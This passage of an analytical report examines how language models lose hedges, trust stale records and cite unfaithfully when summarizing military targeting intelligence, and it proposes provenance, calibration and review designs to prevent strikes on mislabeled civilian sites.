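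In this test, the models were given the current date and the date each document was last modified, and were instructed to prefer the newest information. Putting the newest passage first raised Llama's score to 75 but lowered Qwen's to −3. Giving newer documents more weight in the search reduced the chance of finding an outdated document among the first five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the chance of finding a current one from 87% to 70%.

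Although these were 2024 models and Wikipedia's old and new versions are unusually alike, the result is a reason not to rely on a printed date alone. For Minab, preferring new documents could even have done harm. If staff revalidated the entry after 2019, as Senator Kaine wrote, the newest document would have repeated the military label, and the older note would have been right.

### Conflicting sources

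In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how language models handle contradictory military intelligence. They turned 136 conflicts since 1945 into anonymous battle scenarios and asked nine models to write a plan for each. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the tactical details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 0.84 on the original scenarios and 0.48 when 40% of the details were contradictory. Removing 40% of the sentences instead lowered its score only to 0.74.

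The score measures the quality of a battle plan, with up to 3 points for choosing the right targets, 3 for assigning suitable forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting friendly troops. Three AI judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each plan separately. The researchers averaged the results and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. The best model therefore fell from about 8.4 to 4.8 out of 10.

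The conflicting reports replaced the original details, so the correct information was sometimes gone, and the drop therefore does not measure how often the model overlooked a contradiction. If a scenario originally placed the main enemy force in the north and the replacement put it in the south, a careful human planner might also choose the wrong target, but there is no human score for comparison.

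The scoring also gave no points for noting that reports disagreed or for asking for another look before attacking, which are often the best responses in intelligence work. A model that recommended sending a drone first could score lower on timing than one that guessed correctly and attacked at once.

All three AI judges were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues compared AI judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but the detailed results cover the plans' legality, not their quality. They also found that models tended to follow one version of events and ignore the conflict, though they give no count. This would be more worrying than the low score, because a commander reading the plan would not learn that another version existed.

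The web-search experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence that models have trouble resolving conflicts, because the correct documents remained available. Neither experiment measures how often models warn users that two sources disagree. A test of that would keep both reports in the text and give the model credit for pointing out the conflict.

### Passing summaries along a chain

Intelligence often goes through several summaries before it reaches a decision-maker. The invented example below uses the building that housed ammunition in 2016 and became a clinic in 2019. The qualifiers in bold are missing from the next version.

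| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original report | Imagery from May 2016 shows trucks, earth banks and a double fence. The building probably stores ammunition, **but no source has seen inside it**. |
| First summary | **As of May 2016**, imagery suggests that the building **probably** stores ammunition. |
| Second summary | **Imagery suggests that** the building stores ammunition. |
| Third summary | The building is an ammunition store. |

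A planner who reads the first summary in 2023 can see that the information is seven years old, but one who reads only the third has no reason to check its age. Each version differs little from the one before, so a reviewer who compares only consecutive versions might approve all three.

If a hedge had a 45% chance of surviving each summary, as in the better ordinary results of Du and colleagues, its chance of surviving three would be

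0.45³ ≈ 9%.

It would be 24% with the best result under their stricter instruction, about 62.5%. Real losses may not follow this pattern. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round. The change in radiology sentences kept growing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five.

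Errors also become harder to detect as AI agents pass them along. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested chains of agents that analyzed financial information, in which each agent received only the previous one's text. The share of false statements that went undetected rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last. A single check at the end reduced the share of errors that survived only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%. By then the agents had turned specific numbers into general narrative, so there was little left to check.

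A fact can be passed on without the note attached to it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tracked information that carried a marker limiting who was allowed to see it. When one agent dropped the marker, the next had no sign that the information was restricted and could disclose it. Caveats could disappear in the same way, as the warning about a fabricator did before the Iraq war.

Firm warnings can weaken as well. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied findings that should have stopped an agent from continuing a task. Some handoffs kept the subject of the warning but did not make clear that the next agent had to stop. A chain of handoffs could similarly reduce "do not strike until someone has checked the building" to "the building may need checking". This makes the claim less certain, but it is as dangerous as losing a hedge.

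Strong models can relay plain facts with little loss when that is their only task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote briefings of twelve facts each and had a model restate them six times. The stronger model kept at least 97.3% of the facts, whatever the format of the message, while a much smaller model kept between 61% and 82%. When Zeng inserted a wrong name partway through the small model's chains of restatements, the error was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of cases.

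This is consistent with the studies that found heavy losses, because Zeng's models had to repeat the whole message, while a summarizer must decide what to leave out. The facts were also names, quantities and rules, and Zeng did not measure how well hedges survived. It is unsurprising that the wrong name persisted, since nothing in the message could have revealed the error, but the same is true of a mislabeled building in a target database.

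Models can also introduce errors when they convert relative dates. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a task set on Thursday, 30 November 2023, with a deadline of "next Friday", meaning 8 December. One model converted the phrase to 1 December and passed on only that date. The next model, which could not see the original phrase, used the wrong date. The same kind of error could turn an analyst's "last month" into a false as-of date.

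In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times, and the general picture survived better than the details. Other programs could still use the notes to predict whether a patient would return to hospital, but they became worse at assigning detailed diagnostic codes. Similarly, a rephrased report on a building might keep "military site" but lose "eastern half only".

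Earlier work showed that repeated processing alone could distort a text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through repeated translations, and *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked changes in tone, difficulty and length as texts passed along a chain. Neither paper focused on hedges, which researchers only later began to measure in such chains.

### How far the results apply to intelligence work

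The experiments used public models. Intelligence agencies may run the same models with different instructions, search tools and human checks, so the exact percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply there. The kinds of error are more likely to carry over, because they appeared in several models and subjects, and because running a model on a classified network does not by itself change how it summarizes.

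Models might preserve expressions of doubt better in intelligence reports than in scientific papers, because American analysts use fixed probability terms. Radiologists also have established ways of expressing doubt, and Belem and colleagues suggest that such conventions may help explain why models changed radiology sentences less often, though they did not establish the cause. However, the radiology sentences kept gaining certainty when models rewrote them repeatedly, which is a bad sign for intelligence reports that are rewritten many times.

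Intelligence work is harder in other respects. An analyst may have many copies of an old label and only one observation that contradicts it, and the enemy may be trying to mislead the analyst. A planner may also have no quick way to inspect a building, whereas a reader of a medical summary can often go back to the patient.

The strongest models in these tests included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have since released better ones. The newer models may well find more of the right documents and copy facts more reliably. It is less safe to assume that they preserve the hedges in their sources, because larger models in Belem and colleagues' study did better on only some tasks.

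Agencies could measure how often their own systems lose caveats by testing them on old reports. Where the reports use fixed probability terms, a program could do part of the scoring by counting how often "likely" was kept, changed to "very likely" or dropped. A fair test would also give the same reports to human staff under the same deadline, because people lose caveats too, and an agency choosing between the two needs to know which loses more.

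## Showing uncertainty: calibration, wording and warnings

A summary that keeps every hedge helps only if the stated doubt is accurate and the reader acts on it. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and people who receive hundreds of similar warnings have little reason to investigate any one of them.

### What calibration measures

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove right. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 statements and 70 of them prove right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

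Averages can hide such errors. Suppose the same model marks another 100 statements as 50% sure, and 70 of those prove right too. Over all 200 statements, its average confidence is 70% and so is its accuracy, although it was 20 points too high in one group and 20 points too low in the other. Researchers therefore sort answers into bands by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

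ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − share correct in band b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the two errors no longer cancel and the ECE is 20 points.

In the example, the model's 90% statements are also right no more often than its 50% statements, so its confidence doesn't help an analyst choose which ones to check. If the model marked everything as 70% sure, it would be perfectly calibrated and just as unhelpful. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

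The Brier score reflects both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the first 100 statements it is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25.

If the model had marked them as 70% sure, the score would have been 0.21. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its lowest expected score by reporting the true probability.

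A well-calibrated model may still have to withhold many correct answers to filter out its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

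### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software can use the probabilities of the tokens in an answer as a confidence score. This takes almost no extra computing, but many commercial models don't give users access to the probabilities, as Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

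The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models and changed only that text. The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 57% when the answers followed a bare question and 76% when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The confidence that the models stated in words scored 70% on the same answers, so either method could look better, depending on the preceding text.

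A second method is to run the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. If nine runs out of ten give the same answer, the confidence is 90%. A third is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and needs only one run, but the number may reflect a tendency to sound sure. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stated confidence was systematically too high, especially in models that developers had tuned to follow instructions.

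Agreement and stated confidence work better together than separately. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The table gives the average AUROC over 17 sets of questions.

| Method | Runs per question | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
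| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Both combined | 2 | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |

Two runs with both signals did better than eight runs with either one. Results were weakest in law, where a single stated confidence reached only 57.4% and the combination with two runs reached 65.4%. That is a poor sign for intelligence work, which, like law, involves weighing arguments from texts more often than computing an answer.

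Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that none was best in every case. Calibration depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the models gave one answer and a confidence, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 23.5 points. It fell to 14.1 when they had to list several possible answers with probabilities adding up to 100%, and averaging five such runs reduced it to 8.6.

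Inferring confidence from phrases such as "I am not very sure" was the least reliable of the four methods tested for eliciting a stated confidence. These phrases are usually the only sign of confidence that a summary's reader sees.

### How well recent models do

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a confidence with every answer. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

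Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model and one of Google's newest in the test, came last at 0.367, so newer models do not always do well. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The best models usually gave their answers to these questions about 25% confidence. That is encouraging for intelligence work, where the available sources often do not contain the answer.

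The same two leading models did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Scale AI, which runs the ranking, computes a calibration error from the confidence each model states. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly and had an error of 50%. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the calibration error. An outside review suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gave the right answer to one of those would look overconfident.

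Calibration also varies widely when models answer from documents. In Wang and Zhang's test, GPT-5-mini's ECE was about 1 point on conversational questions about a supplied passage. *NOVA* (2026) tested four models with passages that a search program had retrieved, some of them irrelevant or misleading, and found average errors above 40 points. The two studies tested different models, so the passages may not explain the whole gap. An agency would have to measure calibration on its own documents.

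Training can reduce the problem. After the calibration training described in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model gave low confidence to most of the answers it still got wrong, and its accuracy did not fall.

### Sure of the document, wrong about the building

A model can be well calibrated about what a document says while the document is out of date. Suppose a record describes a building as an ammunition store, and a model is 95% sure that it has read the record correctly. If someone last observed the building seven years ago and 1% of such records go wrong each year, the chance that the description is both correctly read and still true is

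0.95 × e^(−0.07) ≈ 89%.

If a record lists who lives in a rented house, and the chance of a change each year is 20% (an invented figure), the same calculation gives about 23%. The model's confidence is 95% in both cases. If an analyst mislabeled the building, the description is false even if the model read it well.

Repeated runs don't show whether a record is out of date. Ten runs on the same old record will probably agree, but this is circular reporting within a single program, since every run relies on the same record.

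Models also show little doubt about facts that have changed since their training. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 3,511 questions, such as who heads a government, coaches a team or owns a company. Existing methods based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness barely distinguished changed facts from the others, with AUROCs between 49% and 56%.

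The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activity, and it reached 80% to 93%. The models' internal states therefore contained some information about which facts were likely to be out of date, but the models' confidence did not reflect it. The probe requires access to a model's internals, and it would probably be of little use for an obscure depot that hardly appeared in the training data.

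A model may abandon even a correct and confident answer when given an outdated document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform rules had been reversed. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents. When the researchers added a single outdated medical document, the model abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers.

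Telling the model to trust the document made this worse. In tests of a Llama and a Qwen model, an outdated document overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers when the prompt did not include this instruction, and 66% and 75% when it did. Telling a system to rely strictly on the official database is a sensible precaution against invented facts, but it may also make the system more likely to repeat a stale record.

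Ahmed and colleagues also showed models the same old document with two current dates, one before the rule changed and one after. The dates alone had little effect. When the text included the old rule's end date, the two largest models answered correctly for both dates in 47 to 50 of 50 cases. A stale building record has no such end date, because nobody noticed the change. The nearest substitute is an age limit, like the currency requirement for listed targets.

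### What readers take from the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from the text. The 301 participants, all US residents, each read 40 answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right. They could not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers had taken from token probabilities.

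The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 75% to 78%. People reading the models' ordinary explanations reached only 59% to 60%, so the explanations did not convey information that was available inside the models. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers' confidence followed the wording, as it should. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A long paragraph about a building could therefore make a planner more confident than a single line based on the same old photograph.

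The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers of these answers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at spotting wrong answers. This reanalysis of the same data involved no new readers, but it suggests that accurate hedges work. A program could use the fixed probability terms of Directive 203 as hedges if it chose each term based on measured confidence instead of using the model's default wording.

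Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge to draw on. Those who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers can use a hedge to decide when to doubt an answer, but they then need something else to consult, such as a new satellite image.

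### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is right. Military accidents have involved both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification and crews' habit of accepting its settings contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as a case of aversion. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification under stress and shot the plane down.

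Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

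Participants changed their answer after AI advice 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little, and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, while harder images raised it by 3.5. Because the advice was sometimes right, these figures measure reliance rather than error.

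Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

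Those percentages also count trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The two groups were equally likely to reject correct advice, and did so in about 45% of all trials, although some participants who rejected it may simply have trusted their first answer.

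Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to the adviser's reliability. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the description mentioned extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both conditions. Information about reliability may therefore help trained staff more than the civilian results suggest.

The study can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task than the other participants, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52%, and they took the survey three years later, when more people had used AI. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when no alert appears. Participants could look at the wings, whereas a planner who sees only an old label has nothing to compare it with.

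Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend testing mid-career and senior officers next. Working intelligence analysts would be at least as important to test, because they write and check the records officers rely on.

Greater accuracy can increase the danger of overreliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Analysts using a target database in which 98.6% of the entries are right may therefore stop checking them.

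### Why people pass over warnings

Suppose that a list has 1,000 records and that 14 of them are wrong. Software puts an age warning on 600 records, including all 14. The warning has missed nothing, but the chance that a flagged record is wrong is only

14 / 600 ≈ 2.3%.

Before the software ran, the chance for any record was 1.4%. A warning on more than half the list therefore adds very little information about any single record.

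Checking all 600 flagged records at 20 minutes each takes 200 hours, or about 14 hours for every error found. An analyst who checks them in random order has a 48% chance of finding no errors in the first 30, which take ten hours. A colleague who dismisses every warning without looking will be right 586 times out of 600 and may never learn about the 14 errors. Both will conclude from experience that most of the warnings are false alarms.

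This helps explain how commanders could have bypassed general warnings before the Minab strike, but it doesn't justify doing so. A check that costs 20 minutes and has a 2.3% chance of finding an error is worth making if the error would do more harm than

20 minutes / 0.023 ≈ 14 hours of work.

For a list of office furniture, it probably wouldn't. For a list of buildings to bomb, it obviously would.

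Raising the age limit would make the warnings rarer and more meaningful, but more wrong records would go unflagged. Suppose that a stricter rule flags only the 200 oldest records, including eight of the 14 wrong ones. Then 4% of flagged records would be wrong, and checking them all would take 67 hours. The other six wrong records would no longer carry a warning, and a planner may assume that a record without one is safe.

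### A flag, a queue or a block

A soft flag is a mark that the user can ignore. A ranked queue orders records so that staff check the most doubtful or dangerous first. A block stops anyone from using a record until a named person signs to release it. The table applies these three warnings to the 600 flagged records, assuming that a 20-minute check always exposes an error.

| Design | What staff do | Staff time | Wrong records found, of 14 |
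|---|---|---|---|
| Soft flag | Check one flagged record in 20 | 10 hours | 0.7 on average |
| Unranked list | Check 120 records in random order | 40 hours | 2.8 on average |
| Ranked queue | Check the top 120 records | 40 hours | 8.8, if the ranking is good |
| Block, signature only | Spend one minute signing for each record | 10 hours | 0 |
| Block, new look required | Check all 600 records before signing | 200 hours | 14 |

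The soft flag takes the least effort to use and delays nobody. It suits work where someone can correct mistakes later, such as a first draft of a background paper. As with Maven's flags, specific wording would make a soft flag harder to ignore.

The figure for the ranked queue comes from Elbadry and colleagues, who simulated checking a fifth of a set of facts. Ranking by their probe found 63% of the outdated facts, while ranking by how quickly facts tend to change found 49%. Nobody has shown that either method would do as well on buildings. The second method is easier to adapt because it needs only statistics on how often different kinds of sites change use. If it also found 49% of the wrong records here, it would catch about seven of the 14.

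A queue for targets should also account for the possible harm. A building with a 2% chance of being a school should be checked before a shed with a 4% chance of being empty. The main risk of a queue is that planners under pressure may treat the unchecked records at the bottom as cleared. In the example, about five of those 480 records are wrong.

A block prevents that, but its value depends on what the signature requires. If an officer can release a record in one minute without looking at anything new, he or she could sign all 600 and find no errors, and the file would look better checked than before. The officer should have to open a recent image, enter its date and note what the building appears to be. This check takes the full 200 hours and delays 586 correct records along with the 14 wrong ones, so commanders will sometimes need to override the block in an emergency.

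The queue and the block work best together. The 400 unflagged records are available at once. Staff spend the first 40 hours of work checking the 120 flagged records at the top of the queue, and the block holds the other 480 until someone checks them. A team of twenty would finish the 120 in two hours and the 480 in another eight. That delay of one working day would be too long for mobile launchers but acceptable for a fixed site.

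## Building provenance into model outputs: designs and their limits

Software can warn that a record is old only if it has the date when someone last observed the site. Many records don't hold that date in a usable form, and a language model that summarizes them cannot supply it. One remedy is to store provenance with each fact and keep it attached to any sentence a model writes from that fact.

For a claim such as "the building is a naval facility", a reader would need the source, the as-of date, a list of what people and programs had done to the information since, and the number of independent origins behind the claim. An origin is an observation, such as a satellite image or a visit, that does not come from another record.

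The following invented record resembles the one for Minab. In June 2013 a satellite photographs a building on the coast, and an analyst enters it in the target database as a "naval facility". In 2019 a second analyst studies a new image and notes in a separate tool that the building has its own street entrance and a painted playground, and is probably a school. In 2021 a reviewer rereads the original entry, orders no new imagery and marks it as reviewed. In 2026 a planner asks a language model what the building is.

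### Tracing a claim to its origins

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a model for recording such histories, in April 2013. PROV is not tied to any field, and Dublin Core lists uses from scientific reproducibility to audit trails.

W3C's *PROV-DM* sets out the main parts. An entity is a thing with a history, such as an image, a database entry or a paragraph. An activity uses or produces entities, as when someone interprets an image. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears responsibility for what happened. Links between entities show which came from which. For the building, the history would look like this:

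| Entity | Activity that produced it | Agent | Comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, June 2013 | Satellite pass | Imagery agency | Nothing earlier |
| Entry "naval facility", July 2013 | Interpreting image A | First analyst | Image A |
| Image B, 2019 | Satellite pass | Imagery agency | Nothing earlier |
| Note "probably a school", 2019 | Interpreting image B | Second analyst | Image B |
| Reviewed entry, 2021 | Rereading the entry | Reviewer | Entry of 2013 |
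| Summary, 2026 | Summarizing | Language model | Reviewed entry |

A program counts the summary's origins by following the last column backward until it reaches something with no earlier source. The summary leads to the reviewed entry, then to the 2013 entry and then to image A, so the claim has one origin. The count would stay at one even if ten target folders repeated the label. In Belgrade, the same procedure could have shown that the databases with the embassy's old address were copies.

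The count of origins depends on people and programs recording links from each entry to its source. If someone retypes "naval facility" into another database without a link, the program will count two origins instead of one. Missing links make evidence look more independent than it is, so where links may be missing, the display should read "at most two origins".

Separate observations can also share one mistaken interpretation, as the sightings of the white Toyota in Kabul did. PROV partly helps because it records agents as well as entities. A program could use those records to report that the same analyst interpreted all five images behind a label, but it could not detect that five different analysts had heard the same rumor before they looked.

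The links may be guesses. An archivist who reconstructs the history of an old entry might assume it came from a particular image because the dates match. *PROV-DM* allows for this with "bundles", which record the provenance of the provenance. A reader could then distinguish a link that software logged at the time from one that somebody inferred ten years later.

### Two dates for every fact

PROV can record when someone created or used an entity, but an entry's creation date can differ from the date of the fact in it. The reviewed entry dates from 2021, and its fact from 2013. Databases can store these dates separately through bitemporal storage, which gives each row one pair of dates for the period when the fact was true and another for the period when the database contained it. The international standard for the database language SQL has supported both kinds of period since 2011.

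Suppose that in April 2026 staff establish that the building became a school in 2016. An ordinary database might simply overwrite "naval facility" with "school". A bitemporal one keeps the old row and adds two new ones:

| Use | When it held in the world | When the database contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Naval facility | From 2013, no end date | July 2013 to April 2026 |
| Naval facility | 2013 to 2016 | Since April 2026 |
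| School | From 2016, no end date | Since April 2026 |

An analyst can now ask what the building was in 2020 and get "school", while an investigator can ask what the database showed planners in February 2026 and get "naval facility". The second question matters after a mistaken strike because nobody can judge a commander's decision fairly without knowing what information was available at the time.

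This method doesn't expose a stale record by itself. Until April 2026, the only row had no end date, so a program would normally have treated the fact as still true.

The design therefore also needs an as-of date field and a rule that any claim about a later date is an estimate. A query about 2026 would return "naval facility in June 2013, not observed since". The 2021 review would not change the as-of date because it involved no new imagery.

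Many old records have no as-of date. Staff can still set a latest possible date, because nobody can enter an observation before making it. For an entry typed in 1998, the database should store the observation date as "1998 or earlier." Filling the blank with the date the agency moved its records to a new system would be the worst choice, because it would make the oldest entries look like the newest.

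If a database held 100,000 undated records and each took five minutes to trace, tracing them all would take about 8,300 hours. Tracing only the 3,000 that planners were considering for a target list would take 250 hours. Agencies could therefore trace a record's date when someone wants to use it, and require as-of dates on all new entries. Software can log most later steps automatically, but the first analyst still has to identify the image.

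### What a signed image proves

Digital signatures can protect an image's history from tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for this, known to the public as Content Credentials. A camera or editing program writes a manifest, a list of statements about when and where someone made the file, which tools they used and what they changed. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs the manifest with a private key. Another program can check the signature with the matching public key.

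A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The coalition itself says that this cannot establish whether the content is true. It also does not show that the content is current. If the imagery agency signed image A in 2013, the signature would still be valid in 2026 because the pixels would be the same, even though the building had become a school.

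A signature also preserves mistakes. If the first analyst had wrongly captioned the image "naval facility" and signed the caption, the check would confirm who wrote it and that nobody had changed it. A planner who saw a green check mark beside the image could easily think someone had confirmed that the caption was correct.

The capture date inside the manifest is more useful here than the check mark. Changing "June 2013" to a later date would break the signature, so the planner's software could display a reliable as-of date, provided the camera's clock was right and the signer was honest.

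Provenance histories can have gaps. If someone crops an image with a program that doesn't support the standard, the manifest may not mention the crop, and whoever signs the image next implicitly vouches for the crop. People can also remove the manifest, although an invisible watermark may help software find a stored copy of it.

If a briefing slide is made from four images, its manifest records that software checked each image when someone added it. But the manifest usually doesn't include the original images, so a later reader cannot repeat those checks.

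Signatures could help most with pictures from outside the intelligence agencies, because an enemy may have faked them. The coalition lists open-source investigators among the people it wants to serve. But a local resident's photograph of a playground will often have no signature, and software that discarded unsigned pictures could remove the only evidence that a military label was wrong. An unsigned picture is a good reason to recheck the label, even though it is a weak basis for a strike.

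### Whether a citation supports the claim

Many AI systems now put a citation after each sentence. Readers can check whether the cited passage supports the sentence, but it is harder to tell whether the model used that passage to write it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the capital of Germany to illustrate the difference between correct and faithful citations. A model can write "Berlin" based on what it learned in training, then look for a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the document had no part in producing the answer. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document.

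The distinction may matter little when the answer is Berlin, but it matters more if a model takes "naval facility" from the 2013 entry and cites the 2021 review, which contains the same words. A planner who opens the review will find the claim there and may conclude that someone confirmed it in 2021.

The European broadcasters' 2025 study of AI assistants found frequent sourcing faults, but it counted whole answers, so it doesn't give the share of individual citations that fail to support their claims.

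Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether the passage a model cited had produced its claim. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, about 500 questions from each of four collections, with five passages per question, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in an answer, added them to a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again with the originally cited passage still available.

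In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the five passages it was given.

| Question collection | Source of passages | Cited sentences tested | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
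|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

Across the three Wikipedia collections, 145 of 1,123 citations moved, or about one in eight. None of them moved when the researchers left the passages unedited, so the added words caused the change.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully. One did slightly worse on the web pages, where 5.9% of its citations moved. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. The result is unsurprising, since the training never rewarded citing the right passage.

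These percentages do not show how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use, because the researchers set up conditions that encouraged them to be. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the four words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. The model was also small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be harder to mislead.

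Even so, military files could lead a model into the same error without a researcher setting it up. The words "naval facility" may appear in the original entry, the review and every folder they were copied into. If a model chooses citations partly by matching words, there are many wrong documents it could cite, and most of them look newer than the right one.

In one simple design, an ordinary program writes the provenance instead of the model. The model returns the ID of the record it used, and the program fetches that record's dates and origins from the database and prints them beside the model's sentence. The model can still pick the wrong record, but it can't misquote a date or present a review date as an as-of date.

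Staff could also test whether a sentence came from a particular record by removing the record and running the question again. This would reveal little for Berlin, because the model can answer without the record. It should work better for an obscure building, provided that staff also remove every copy of the record. Staff could use the PROV links to find the copies.

### What the planner would see

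An ordinary summary of the invented record might read: "The building is a naval facility (reviewed 2021)." Both parts match the database. An output built on the design described here would look more like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Answer | **Use uncertain.** Naval facility in June 2013, probably a school in 2019 |
| Evidence for "naval facility" | One satellite image, June 2013 |
| Evidence against | Analyst's note from a 2019 image: street entrance, painted playground |
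| Independent origins | One for, one against |
| Last review | 2021, no new imagery |
| Steps since 2013 | Analyst's entry, review, model summary |
| Systems searched | Target database, imagery notes |
| Systems not searched | Local maps and websites |

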